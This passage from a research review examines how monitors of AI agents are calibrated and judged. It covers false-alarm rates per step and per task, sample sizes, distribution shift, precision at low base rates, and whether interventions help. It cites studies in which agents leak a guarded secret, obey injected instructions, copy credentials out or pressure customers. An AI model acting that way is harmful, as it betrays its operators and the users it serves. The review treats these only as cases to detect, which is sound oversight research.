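The within-issue AUROC of 0.61 probably reflects the classifier recognising the models by how they write, not detecting which runs are failing. Shi and Assunção separated the pairs in which the weaker model failed from those in which the stronger model did. The classifier that read all the steps had an AUROC of 0.69 on the first kind and 0.42 on the second, whereas a score that detected trouble in the run itself should exceed 0.5 on both. Adding the classifier's score to issue difficulty and model identity left the pooled AUROC practically unchanged. This was true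 of all 18 versions they tried, including some that used a small language model.

Assunção is an author of both studies, and both rely mainly on programming tasks, so independent tests on other kinds of work would be valuable. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also checked four customer-service domains, where scores based only on difficulty could reach a pooled AUROC of 0.94–0.98. This suggests that the problem is not limited to programming.

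Both studies predict whether an agent will fail its task, not whether it will break a rule, but the same confusion can arise wherever violations are concentrated in certain tasks. If the refund agent mostly pressures customers who ask for large refunds, a judge could get a high AUROC by flagging every large request. The company could use the judge's scores to decide which requests to give to staff from the start, but not to tell which of two agents handling the same request had behaved badly.

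### Testing a particular monitor

To find out what its monitor responds to, a company can start by labelling the violation itself. For the rule against pressuring customers, reviewers would have to mark whether the agent applied pressure, not whether the customer complained or the task failed. Yu and colleagues had to label consistency and safety separately to show that most inconsistent plans were safe.

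The company should also run the same request several times with the same model and compare the runs that broke the rule with those that kept it. Only requests with both outcomes help. If a request leads to a violation with probability q, the probability that r independent runs include both outcomes is

1 − qʳ − (1 − q)ʳ.

At the refund agent's base rate of 0.1%, ten runs of a typical request would include both violations and compliant runs about 1% of the time. For a request that leads to a violation in 10% of runs, this would happen 65% of the time. The company would therefore do better to choose requests that are more likely to make the agent break the rule, though the result would then describe the monitor's performance on those requests and not on ordinary ones.

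Finally, the monitor should beat a trivial baseline, such as the size of the refund, the type of request or the number of messages so far. For physical systems, run length is also a useful baseline, since it alone has predicted robot failures. The most useful comparison, which Shi and Assunção made, is whether combining the monitor's score with the baseline ranks violations better than the baseline alone. If it doesn't, the company can use the baseline, which takes almost no computation and makes it obvious what triggers the warnings.

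## Does a false-alarm rate set in testing hold in use?

Suppose a company has a score that tracks violations, and sets the threshold so that the monitor wrongly flags 5% of acceptable cases in testing. Researchers disagree about whether the company should expect 5% in use. The testers may have counted false alarms per step when the operator needs to know the rate per task. They may have had too few acceptable cases to establish the rate, or the cases in use may differ from those in testing. Even if the rate holds exactly, the people who answer the warnings may find that a larger share of them are false than in testing, if violations are much rarer in use than in the test set.

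### Counting per step and paying per task

A false-alarm rate of p per step becomes 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ over n independent steps, because a task avoids a false alarm only if none of its steps triggers one. At 5% per step, the monitor flags 40.1% of acceptable ten-step tasks. To keep the rate per task at 5%, the company would need a rate of about 0.5% per step.

Real steps are not independent, so the size of the effect must be measured. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, placed two language-model agents in a simulated workspace. One held a secret, such as an access token, that its operator had told it never to share, and the other pressed for it for up to 20 rounds. A probe read the first agent's activations before each call to the model and predicted whether that call would reveal the secret. Raghav set the threshold to flag 5% of calls in control episodes, where nobody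 asked for the secret.

In new episodes where the model Qwen3-32B refused throughout, the probe flagged 5.5% of calls, close to the 5% rate set in testing. But those episodes had a median of 23 calls, and 59% of them (30 of 51) contained at least one flag. If flags were independent, a 5% rate per call would produce at least one flag in 69% of 23-call episodes. The measured figure is lower because the flags clustered, with all 77 falling in those 30 episodes.

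If a flag sends one call to a reviewer, the rate per call describes the workload and 5.5% may be acceptable. If a flag halts the agent, the monitor would stop most of the agents that were keeping the rule. Raghav therefore also tried a stricter threshold, which flagged about one refusing episode in twenty:

| | Threshold set per call | Threshold set per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Calls flagged in refusing episodes | 77 of 1,407 | 2 of 1,407 |
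| Refusing episodes flagged | 30 of 51 | 2 of 51 |
| Leaking calls caught | 31 of 38 | 8 of 38 |
| Leaking episodes flagged by the first leak | 33 of 38 | 10 of 38 |

The same probe catches 82% of leaking calls or 26% of leaking episodes, depending on whether the 5% false-alarm rate is measured per call or per episode. The 26% may be optimistic, because Raghav chose the stricter threshold on the test episodes to show the trade-off. A threshold chosen on the probe's training episodes flagged 29% of refusing test episodes instead of 5%. A probe usually separates its training examples better than new ones, which makes false alarms look rarer than they will be.

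The remedy is to calibrate on whole runs, using each run's most suspicious score, as Schirmer and colleagues do. An alternative is to divide the permitted false-alarm rate among the steps, but this requires far more data. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) compares the two methods for image generators that build a picture in stages. With 18 stages and a 5% limit, setting any threshold requires at least 359 acceptable runs if the limit is divided, compared with 19 if calibration uses whole runs. Dividing the limit can also make the threshold for a warning needlessly strict, because false alarms at neighbouring stages tend to occur together.

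*ConfGuard* (2026) shows that a monitor can exceed its false-alarm limit when it is calibrated on the wrong unit of data. The monitor checks agents that advise on machine maintenance, and escalates windows of data that fail its checks. It was allowed to escalate at most 5% of acceptable windows. After calibration on separate windows, it wrongly escalated 9.8% on average in fleets where every machine ran to failure. Calibrating on each machine's whole history kept the average below 5%. The monitor adds a window to its history only if the window passes, so each decision can affect later ones, and calibration on separate windows probably didn't account for this.

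### Too few acceptable cases

Showing with 95% confidence that a monitor's false-alarm rate is below 5% takes at least 59 acceptable cases with no false alarms. A monitor with a true rate of 5% has a 95% chance of raising no warning on one acceptable case. Its chance of raising none is 5.1% over 58 cases and 4.8% over 59, so 59 is the smallest number that brings the chance of a clean record below 5%.

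The same reasoning applies when the testers use the cases to choose the threshold. With 59 cases, the only threshold they can justify is the most suspicious score among them. If they have fewer than 59, they can't justify any threshold, and the procedure that Sadhuka and colleagues recommend sets it to infinity, so the monitor never warns.

A threshold set with the minimum number of acceptable cases is valid but may be too high. If it is the highest of 59 scores, a new acceptable case exceeds it with an average probability of one in 60, or 1.7%. That is about a third of the 5% the company was willing to accept, and the monitor will miss violations that a lower threshold would catch. Gao had 69 acceptable cases in one test and had to use the highest score as the threshold. In another test, with 372 cases, Gao could use the twelfth-highest, which gives an average false-alarm rate of 3.2%.

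A data set can contain fewer independent cases than its size suggests. In Gao's test on agents that use business software through a browser, 173 test runs produced 2,237 recorded decisions. But the runs were variations on a limited number of task templates, and only 28 templates supplied acceptable runs for the test. The calibration set had 23 templates, too few to set a threshold for the monitor. Recording more decisions from the same templates would not have helped.

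### When the cases in use differ

More calibration data can't help if the acceptable cases in use come from a different distribution. Gao looked for this problem by fixing thresholds with 95% confidence on one set of cases and applying them to a separate test set, in four settings. Two used published test data with known earlier results, and Gao fixed the protocol for the other two in advance. These are the results for monitors that combined activations with information visible in the text:

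| What the monitor predicted | Acceptable calibration cases | False alarms, 5% limit | Detection, 5% limit | False alarms, 10% limit | Detection, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an input is high-stakes | 69 | 0.7% | 64.2% | 2.3% | 74.2% |
| Whether a model will refuse a request | 372 | 2.4% | 71.9% | 9.1% | 78.2% |
| Whether an agent will obey injected instructions | 100 | 0% | 2.6% | 20.0% | 57.9% |
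| Whether a browser agent will fail | 23 | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold |

False alarms stayed within the limits for high-stakes inputs and for refusals, although detection was below the 80% Gao required. In the refusal test, 207 of the 969 requests had appeared in the training data. On the other 762, false alarms were still within both limits, at 2.1% and 7.2%. A monitor that used only visible text slightly exceeded the 10% limit, at 11.8% on all requests and 10.5% on the unseen ones.

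The 10% thresholds clearly failed in the test with injected instructions, which used AgentDojo. The monitor using only activations raised false alarms on 14 of 75 acceptable cases (18.7%), and the text-only and combined monitors each raised 15 (20.0%). The activation monitor's threshold was the fifth-highest of 100 calibration scores, which should flag about 4 of 75 new cases from the same distribution. Gao calculated that it would flag 14 or more only 0.17% of the time, even allowing for an unlucky calibration set. This is good evidence that the calibration and test cases differed, though it may be a little weaker than it looks from that figure, because the calculation treats cases as independent and some of them probably shared a user's task.

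Another monitor in the same test, which averaged the activations over the whole request, produced the result described at the start of the report. Gao had designated it as secondary in advance. Its AUROC was 0.92, but it caught none of the 38 positive cases under the 5% limit and 4 under the 10% limit. It raised no false alarms at either threshold, so it stayed within both limits, but it missed too many positive cases to be of much use.

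Gao cautions that the AgentDojo test had two fewer positive cases than the protocol required. This matters most for the detection rates, because the false-alarm rates come from the 75 acceptable cases.

The other caution is that each case combined ten attempts at the same task, as if the system retried it ten times. A case counted as a false alarm if any acceptable attempt triggered a warning. Gao calls this a stress test and says it does not estimate what would happen in a system that runs each task once. After seeing the results, Gao recalculated the thresholds and rates with fewer attempts per case:

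| Attempts per case | Acceptable test cases | False alarms, text only, 10% limit | False alarms, combined monitor, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 8.8% | 11.8% |
| 3 | 55 | 12.7% | 10.9% |
| 5 | 66 | 12.1% | 10.6% |
| 10 | 75 | 20.0% | 20.0% |

With five attempts or fewer, chance could explain the difference between the rates and 10%, though the samples are too small to rule out a moderate overshoot. The doubling therefore applies to a system that retries each task many times, and 20% should not be taken as the false-alarm rate of activation monitors in general.

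A change in the mix of tasks can push a monitor's false-alarm rate above its limit. Under the 5% limit on AgentDojo, the text-only monitor flagged 2.7% of acceptable cases overall but 14% of those involving the messaging service Slack. Raghav's probe varied similarly, flagging 14.3% of refusing calls in the scenario about an integration code and between 1.9% and 5.7% in the other four. If a company's work shifted towards the integration-code scenario, the probe's overall false-alarm rate would rise from 5.5% towards 14%, even if the monitor and the agent stayed the same.

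Some changes between testing and use have little effect on the false-alarm rate. *ConfGuard* calibrated its monitor on machines whose condition followed a smooth pattern, then used it on machines that switched between operating regimes. The monitor wrongly escalated 4.0% of windows on average, within the 5% limit, but 6.1% in one repetition. Robot monitors have also exceeded a 5% target.

### How the base rate changes precision

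The precision measured in testing usually doesn't hold in use, even when the false-alarm rate does, because precision also depends on the base rate. In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) tested four monitors on agents that write and run code. They had language models generate the runs from 127 patterns of security incident, such as copying credentials to an outside server, and marked the first step at which each violation occurred. Their main test used 108 runs with a violation and 108 without.

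The pattern matcher searches each step for 847 suspicious text patterns. The constraint checker applies 23 categories of rule about files, networks and similar matters. The judge is GPT-4.1-mini, which reads each step in context. The cascade runs the pattern matcher first and sends uncertain steps to the judge. The precision figures in the table follow from the measured rates and the formula for precision:

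| Monitor | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Early Intervention Rate | Precision at a base rate of 8.1% | Precision at a base rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matcher | 86.1% | 77.8% | 23% | 9% | 0.1% |
| Constraint checker | 24.1% | 25.0% | 8% | 8% | 0.1% |
| Judge | 95.4% | 5.6% | 89% | 60% | 1.7% |
| Cascade | 75.9% | 44.4% | 40% | 13% | 0.2% |

The Early Intervention Rate is the share of detected violations for which the first warning comes at the violating step or within the next three. A warning before the violation does not count. The pattern matcher's warnings came on average five steps before the violation, when the work was still harmless, and its Early Intervention Rate was 23%, about what random timing would give. Many of its apparent detections were false alarms in runs that later went wrong. Multiplying the Early Intervention Rate by the detection rate gives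 the share of all violations caught in time, which is 85% for the judge and 20% for the pattern matcher.

Felicia and colleagues report a precision of 60% for the judge at a "realistic" base rate of 8.1%. They calculated this by applying the judge's rates from the 216 test runs to the base rate in their larger collection, where 639 of 7,935 runs contain a violation. They chose 8.1% as a cautious figure, below the failure rates that other benchmarks report. For a company whose agent misbehaves that often, 60% is a fair projection.

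At the refund agent's base rate of 0.1%, the same detection and false-alarm rates give

0.954 × 0.001 / (0.954 × 0.001 + 0.056 × 0.999) = 1.7%.

On 100,000 tasks a day, the judge would raise about 95 correct warnings and 5,600 false ones. To keep precision at 60%, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5.6% to about 0.06%. Establishing a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 4,700 acceptable runs, and the test had 108.

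A more cautious judge helps, but most warnings would still be false at the lower base rate. With OpenAI's o4-mini in place of GPT-4.1-mini, the false-alarm rate was 0.9% and the detection rate 88%, which gives a precision of about 9% at that base rate. The 0.9% comes from a single false alarm in 108 runs, so the true rate could easily be several times higher.

The judge's false-alarm rate also varied greatly between test sets. On a larger set of 1,278 runs, GPT-4.1-mini had a false-alarm rate of 36.4% and a detection rate of 62%. The pattern matcher's false-alarm rate there was 18.6%, lower than the judge's, which reversed their ranking on the smaller set. Felicia and colleagues had used the templates behind the larger set to develop their detection patterns. They argue that this made its acceptable runs unusually easy for the pattern matcher and unusually hard for the judge, and that the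 smaller set gives unbiased estimates. The smaller set may be the right one for comparing the monitors, but an operator still has to ask which set is more like the work the agent will do. With the rates from the larger set, the judge's precision would be 13% at a base rate of 8.1% and 0.2% at a base rate of 0.1%.

Existing monitors already raise many false alarms in tests. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) examined four combinations of monitor and data set and found that 39.4% to 57.9% of warnings were for safe runs. False and correct warnings often had similar scores, so a stricter threshold would have removed many of both. If violations are rarer in use than in those data sets, the share of false warnings will be even higher.

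### Resetting the threshold and checking it in use

Defenders of a fixed limit can reply that none of these results contradicts the guarantee. Schirmer and colleagues state that the calibration cases must be exchangeable with the cases in use, and their limit already covers whole runs. The published method specifies the minimum number of cases, and a limit on false alarms does not guarantee a particular precision. The limits hold when these conditions are met. The monitor in *ConfGuard* wrongly escalated between 2.1% and 3.4% of windows on average, under its 5% limit, when the calibration and deployment fleets were drawn in the same way.

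This reply is mathematically correct and answers most of the complaints about counting and sample size, since a careful designer can avoid those problems. It leaves open whether the conditions hold in a particular deployment. Schirmer and colleagues took their calibration and test cases from the same collections, so their experiments could confirm that the method works when nothing changes but could not show how often things change.

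An operator can reset the threshold when conditions change. For false alarms, this requires only acceptable cases, which are plentiful. The refund agent completes 59 tasks in under a minute, although someone still has to confirm that they are acceptable. The browser agent needed 59 different task templates, which could take months to collect. Resetting restores only the false-alarm rate. If acceptable tasks have started to look more suspicious, the new threshold must be harder to reach, and the monitor will miss more violations.

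Repeated resets also weaken the guarantee. Gao notes that the confidence statement covers one threshold, not a series chosen in response to events. If each of twelve monthly resets has an independent 5% chance of exceeding the limit, the chance that at least one does so during the year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. An operator who wants 95% confidence for the whole year needs about 99.6% confidence for each reset, which raises the minimum number of acceptable cases from 59 to 107.

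When violations are rare, almost all warnings are false, so an operator can check the false-alarm rate in use with very little labelling. Under a 5% limit, the refund agent's monitor should raise at most about 5,100 warnings a day, even if it catches all 100 violations. If it raises 6,000, either the false-alarm rate has risen above 5% or violations have become about ten times as common. Reviewers can tell which by reading a sample of the flagged tasks.

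The more tasks a system does, the sooner a check can detect a change in its false-alarm rate. By the first-order approximation for CUSUM, detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes about 450 tasks, if the operator accepts one needless alert per 10,000 tasks. The refund agent does that many in under seven minutes, but a system that does 50 tasks a week takes nine weeks. The operator of the slower system would do better to repeat Gao's calculation on the first few dozen acceptable tasks, which could reveal a large mismatch much sooner. Both operators should also count false alarms separately for each type of task, since the overall rate can be acceptable even when one type has a rate of 14%.

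Missed violations are much harder to count. In the example at the start of the report, 5 of the 98,906 tasks without a warning broke the rule, so a random sample of 1,000 of them would contain a missed violation only about 5% of the time. The company could instead insert artificial violations into the stream and see how many the monitor catches. If it inserted 59 and the monitor caught them all, the company could be 95% confident that the monitor detects more than 95% of violations of that kind. It would still know little about how well the monitor detects kinds that nobody had thought to insert.

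To settle the wider dispute, researchers would have to fix a threshold in advance, leave it unchanged on real traffic for months, and report false alarms per task for each period and each group of users. The studies here used benchmarks, simulations or runs that language models had generated. They show that the false-alarm rate can exceed its limit by an amount ranging from about one percentage point to a factor of six, but they don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

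## Do accurate warnings lead to better outcomes?

A monitor can rank violations well and keep to its false-alarm rate in use, yet still leave its operator worse off. Its warnings may come too late to help, or acting on a false alarm may ruin work that was going well. Some researchers therefore judge a monitor by what happens when someone acts on its warnings, while others judge it by how well it detects violations. *Learn then Bet* (2026), which takes the second approach, trains monitors to decide when to intervene in an agent's run and proves limits on their rates of false alarms and missed detections. Error rates are practical because a developer can measure them without knowing what each customer will do with a warning. Researchers disagree about whether low error rates are enough to predict a good outcome.

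### What a robot can still recover from

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues studied this with simulated robot arms. They used two models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. They saved the complete state of the simulation every 8 or 10 steps over 1,562 runs, 262 of which failed. Their method, RESCUE, restores these states and tries different responses from each, which produced 128,340 branches.

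In some branches the robot continued with small random changes to its movements. In others it followed a scripted recovery, in which the arm paused, sometimes lowered and opened its gripper, moved back, and resumed the task. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated the loss from a third response, stopping and resetting, without simulating it.

They call a state recoverable if at least one available response has an estimated chance of 50% or more of finishing the task in the remaining steps. In the main test, OpenVLA-OFT attempted 481 variations of its tasks and failed 66:

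| Responses available | Failed runs with a recoverable state | Median step of the last recoverable state |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 14 of 66 | 44 |
| Scripted recovery | 33 of 66 | 64 |
| Either | 34 of 66 | 64 |

In the other 32 failed runs, neither response met the 50% standard at any saved state. A monitor could have predicted all of these failures without giving the robot a good chance of finishing the attempt.

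Whether a robot can recover depends on the response as well as the situation. The same script that helped here did harm when the researchers weakened the robot by adding more noise to its movements. In one of those tests, 51 of 87 failed runs included a state from which the robot could have recovered by continuing, but only 41 included one from which it could have recovered by using the script.

When the response was to continue, every monitor warned after the last recoverable state in more than half of the runs that allowed a comparison. That state often came early, which makes the late warnings weaker evidence against the monitors. In the OpenVLA-OFT tests, a warning at a random moment would also have been too late about 73% of the time.

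### The break-even false-alarm rate

A warning that comes too late to save an attempt can still save time, because the operator can stop the robot before it reaches its time limit. A false alarm, however, discards an attempt that would have succeeded. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues apply the expected-cost rule to stopping and resetting, and derive the false-alarm rate at which the savings and losses are equal. With b for the base rate of failure and D for the detection rate, it is

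break-even rate = [b / (1 − b)] × [D × c × (T − t)] / (R + N).

They measure costs in resets and assume that a typical successful run, which takes 97 steps, costs a tenth of a reset. One of their monitors warns when the arm has barely moved for some time. Its values on the 481 variations were:

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| b | Share of runs that fail without a monitor | 13.72% |
| D | Share of failing runs that the monitor stops | 87.9% |
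| c | Cost of one step | 0.00103 resets |
| T | Length of a failing run | 220 steps |
| t | Average step of the warning in a failing run | 133 |
| R | One reset, minus the value of the 54 steps that a false alarm cuts off | 0.944 resets |
| N | Average cost of completing the task from a fresh start, without a monitor | 0.297 resets |

The first bracket is 0.159, the second is 0.0788 and the denominator is 1.241, so the break-even rate is 1.01%. The researchers set the threshold to give a 5% false-alarm rate, but the rate on new runs was 7.25%.

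In 1,000 attempts, about 137 would fail and 863 would succeed. The monitor stops 121 of the failing runs and saves 87 steps on each, a total saving equivalent to about 11 resets. Each false alarm adds work equivalent to 1.24 resets, so the saving would offset about nine false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 7.25%, there are 63, which add work equivalent to about 78 resets. The monitor therefore increased the average work per completed task by the equivalent of 0.0835 resets, or 28%, compared with never intervening.

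A false alarm does much more harm than a missed failure because a failing run ends in a reset anyway. A correct warning saves only the run's remaining steps, equivalent to 0.09 resets, while a false alarm causes an unnecessary reset and another attempt. For the monitor to break even, about 93% of its warnings would have to be correct, but only 66% were.

Even a detector that caught every failure at the first step would need a false-alarm rate of no more than 2.8–3.3% with OpenVLA-OFT, and 2.0–2.4% with π0.5, to avoid a net loss. These limits depend on the values assumed for runs and resets. The monitor still produced a net loss when Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues valued a typical successful run at half a reset. Their formula implies that it would break even if a run were worth about 1.3 resets. A run is unlikely to be worth that much if somebody has to reposition the robot by hand, but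 it could easily be worth more for a program that restarts in a second.

The limit also rises with the base rate, because a monitor can save more when the robot fails more often. In a test where the weakened robot failed 34% of the time, a monitor that read the robot model's activations lowered the cost of a completed task by 0.043 resets. Monitors of this type lowered the cost in three of six tests with weakened robots. The finding that monitors cost more than they save therefore applies only to robots that usually succeed.

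### How detection metrics compare with decision value

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues then asked whether common metrics would have identified which monitors were worth using. They applied five metrics to 15 combinations of monitor and test set. Three metrics were versions of AUROC, one rewarded early detection, and one was the share of warnings that came by the last recoverable state. A combination passed a metric if its score was better than the metric's reference value with 95% confidence. Of the 75 results, 61 were passes. None of the 15 combinations passed when the test was whether acting on the warnings led to lower losses than never intervening.

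The cost test was possible to pass. The researchers gave a fake monitor the true outcomes, and it passed on all four test sets. But the 75 verdicts come from related metrics and overlapping data, so they are much weaker evidence than 75 separate experiments would be.

The AUROC results were high partly because every failed run timed out at 220 steps, while successful runs finished sooner. Run length alone therefore had an AUROC of 1.000. When the researchers scored only an early part of each run, the AUROC of the monitor that checks for movement fell from 0.979 to 0.637.

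Other monitors performed poorly for different reasons. The one that read activations ranked failures well, but a threshold set to give 5% false alarms gave 26.5% on new tasks. Another had a false-alarm rate of only 2.3%, within the limit for a perfect detector, but still slightly increased the estimated cost because it missed failures and warned late. The researchers also chose each threshold to minimise cost, but in five of eight cases the monitor then never warned on the test runs.

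Using the scripted recovery instead of a reset cut losses by a factor of 3 to 13, but in the two main tests no monitor was clearly better than having none. A monitor might be better with an improved recovery. The experiments were all simulated, with assumed costs and one fixed recovery script, so no failure caused real damage or injury.

### Why interventions disrupt good runs

A false alarm can also make a language-model agent fail a task it would otherwise have completed, even when the intervention is only a message. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) ran three agents on the same tasks with and without a critic, a small language model trained to predict failure. When the critic's predicted probability of failure was above 60%, the system either undid the agent's latest action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning. The system could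 intervene up to three times per run.

If r is the share of failing runs that the interventions rescue, and d is the share of successful runs that they ruin, then

change in success rate = b × r − (1 − b) × d.

This is positive only when b exceeds d / (r + d). When an agent seldom fails, interventions can rescue only a few runs but could cause many successful ones to fail.

The critic had an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks it had not seen in training. The table shows the best success rate from four versions of the system, which paired each of the two interventions with either raw or calibrated probabilities. HotpotQA is the set of multi-fact questions described earlier, and ALFWorld is a simulation of household tasks.

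| Agent | HotpotQA, no critic | HotpotQA, with critic | ALFWorld, no critic | ALFWorld, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 16.1% | 16.6% |

On GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, every version lowered MiniMax's success rate by at least 30 percentage points.

Nearly all the harm came from interventions at the first or second step, when the agent was about to succeed. Undoing a correct first action often made the agent abandon the right answer and search for another. The critic then kept intervening until it reached its limit of three. Interventions timed by the critic were only slightly better than interventions at random moments. With Qwen on HotpotQA, the success rate was 57% with no interventions, 51% with the critic at its usual threshold, and 49% with random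 interventions at the same rate as the critic's.

Vasudev and colleagues also estimated the gains from a perfect critic, which would intervene only in runs that would otherwise fail. On HotpotQA, the gains were 7.7 percentage points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax. Such a critic never disrupts a run that would have succeeded, so its gain is b × r, which implies that the intervention rescued only 11–18% of failing runs. Running each task twice and always keeping the better result would have gained 6.7–11 points, although this needs a perfect judge of finished runs and twice the computation.

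The critic's AUROC may be too high a measure of its accuracy, because it pools runs from only 21 test tasks and may partly reflect which tasks were hard, as in the programming studies described earlier. The estimate for a perfect critic avoids this problem, but it applies only to these two simple interventions.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50–100 tasks to estimate b, r and d before turning on interventions. In their ALFWorld pilot with Qwen, b was 89%, r was 12% and d was 56%. Interventions should help when b exceeds 82%, and they did. But the agent succeeded on only about a tenth of the pilot tasks, so the estimate of d rests on very few runs. A company with an unreliable agent would need a larger pilot to learn how often interventions cause failures in runs that would have succeeded.

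### Predicting whether an intervention will help

Two runs can be equally likely to fail and still need different responses, because a stronger model might be able to finish one while the other is impossible to finish. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by replaying agents to the same point in ALFWorld and then trying each of three actions, which were continuing, handing the task to an expert, and quitting. They measured regret, the difference in value between the best action and the one a monitor chose. Value rises with success and falls with steps and handovers, and quitting has a value of zero.

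Among states with a failure score above 0.7, the expert was the best choice in 46% and quitting was best in 48%. No threshold on the failure score could separate the two groups, because they were mixed across its whole range. Recalibrating the agent's confidence reduced its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but left regret at 0.318, because the new scores ranked the states in the same order.

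Changing what the monitor learned to predict reduced regret from 0.513 to 0.094. The researchers trained it to predict the value of handing a run over instead of whether the run would fail. They kept the inputs, the type of model and the method of choosing thresholds the same.

Those comparisons used an ideal expert. In a live test on 300 new tasks, GPT-5.4 took over whenever a policy handed a run to it:

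| Policy | Runs handed over | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over when the failure score is high | 48% | 37% |
| Choose using a model trained on the outcomes of each action | 35% | 45% |
| Hand over every run | 100% | 40% |

The benefit was much smaller elsewhere. On mathematics problems, where the only intervention was to have the same model check its answer, regret fell from 0.423 to 0.394. On HotpotQA, the improvement could have been due to chance. The live test also gave failure a value of −1, and on that scale the best policy averaged only 0.03 more than quitting every task at the start.

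Training such a monitor requires data on the outcomes of actions that the system did not take. Collecting this data roughly doubled the cost of running the agent from each saved point, and is possible only where someone can replay the same situation. A company can replay a refund decision with a simulated customer, but not with a real one.

### The same warnings with a better response

An operator who can't improve the monitor may be able to improve the response. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, built a monitor for programming agents and set its threshold for a false-alarm rate of 25%. Out of every 100 runs by the model Qwen3.6-27B, it stopped about 39, of which 23 would have failed and 16 would have succeeded. The researchers then compared two ways of restarting the stopped runs:

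| Response to a warning | Failing runs rescued, per 100 runs | Good runs lost, per 100 runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 66.6% |
| Start again from nothing | 4.6 | 4.4 | 66.8% |
| Start again with the earlier code changes available | 6.6 | 1.4 | 71.8% |

The agent could inspect the earlier changes and use or ignore them, so a false alarm no longer erased all its work. The stricter 10% threshold gave a success rate of 69.8%, so more false alarms coincided with a better outcome. The improvement required 44% more computation than running the agent once. Written advice from a stronger model raised a weaker agent's success rate by 4.2 points but lowered this agent's by 3.2 points.

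Each restarted run had a fresh budget. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) used 147,002 recorded programming runs to study restarts in which the original run and its replacement share one budget. At 20,000 tokens, their monitors could not distinguish successful from failed runs of the same task (within-task AUROC of about 0.50). Letting the agent continue gave a higher success rate at a lower cost than restarting from nothing in 216 of 224 combinations of settings. In their main data set, with a limit of 75,000 tokens, restarting low-scoring runs reduced the success rate from 46.2% to 41.5%. They tested only restarts that discard the earlier code, and their result agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that starting from nothing gains very little.

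Restarting from scratch can help if it happens at the right moment. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) estimated that restarting at points where measured outcomes favoured a fresh start would raise expected success from 44% to 57%. Restarting where a language-model judge located the mistake did not help, and with GPT-6 Astra as the judge it lowered expected success by 7 points. To check the estimates, the researchers ran 240 restarts at the measured points, and 39% succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing. A live monitor doesn't have those measurements, so the result shows what better timing could achieve, not what current monitors achieve.

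A good response to warnings can also make a monitor look better than it is. *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (Zhang and Chang, 2026), a review of 348 studies, discusses a system that gave agents warnings and information on how to recover. The system raised the share of completed workflows from 10.9% to 28.1%. When its developers moved the same number of warnings to other moments, they detected no effect of timing (a difference of 0.9 percentage points, 95% interval −4.4 to 6.1). The improvement they could detect came from the recovery information. To measure a monitor's contribution, Zhang and Chang recommend comparing it with another trigger, such as randomly timed warnings, while keeping the response the same.

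### Cheap interventions and rare severe harm

Most of the losses in these studies came from interrupting the system. An operator could instead log each warning for someone to review later, which leaves every good run alone and makes d zero. As in the refund example, cheap reviews can be worthwhile even when most warnings are false. With logging, an operator can estimate most of the monitor's value from the detection rate, the false-alarm rate, the base rate and the costs, without a trial of interventions.

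But a log entry can't prevent the run from failing either, so the robots in RESCUE would still have reached their time limits. Logging helps only if a later action is useful, such as recovering the money or fixing a fault before it affects the next customer.

Adding a message to an agent's run takes almost no resources, but it can disrupt good work, so what matters is how rarely it changes the course of a good run. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) found that automatic messages telling programming agents they were repeating themselves cut such loops by over 90% and raised the success rate. The researchers tested the messages on 86 runs already known to have problems, so the result doesn't show how often the messages would have disturbed healthy runs. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) found, in a small sample, that reminders reduced one model's failed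 actions by 6–13% in runs that contained any. In Vasudev and colleagues' study, a short warning cut MiniMax's success rate on HotpotQA from 64% to about 36%.

Task completion is also a poor measure when a monitor is meant to prevent harm, because a robot that runs out of time gets the same score as one that breaks its arm. If one failure in 100 in the RESCUE test had caused damage equivalent to 60 resets, and every correct warning had come in time to prevent it, the monitor with a 7.25% false-alarm rate would have broken even instead of increasing losses by 28%. A test with 66 failures would have about an even chance of including no such accident, so even correct measurements of every outcome could have led to the wrong conclusion about the monitor's value.

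Detecting forbidden actions also leads more directly to prevention. Blocking a $20,000 refund prevents that violation, whereas stopping a failing agent does not make it succeed. The operator still has to count the good tasks lost. Zhang and Chang describe a simulation of errors spreading through a system. Removing the ability to return to a saved state left error containment at 99.5% but reduced task success from 83.3% to 2.6%, a drop that an operator measuring only containment would have missed.

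A monitor can limit this loss by intervening most readily where an error could do the most damage. *AgentTether* (2026), a system that corrects agents when they drift from their task, uses its most sensitive thresholds for destructive actions and its least sensitive for gathering information. Interrupting a file deletion needlessly usually does little harm compared with deleting a file wrongly.

When a harm is very rare, like the $1 billion loss considered earlier, an operator can't wait for real outcomes to judge a monitor. The operator would have to insert artificial violations to measure how often the monitor detects them, check separately that the intervention stops them, and count how many acceptable tasks the intervention ruins. The first test measures a detection rate, so judging a monitor by its consequences still requires error rates.

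## How metrics are chosen in practice and how people respond to warnings

To set a threshold by a permitted error rate or by how harmful each kind of error is, somebody has to put a number on the rate or the harm. The evidence on what practitioners do is much more limited than the theory, but it suggests that many have neither number and that some use a cut-off simply because others in their field do.

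### What practitioners report

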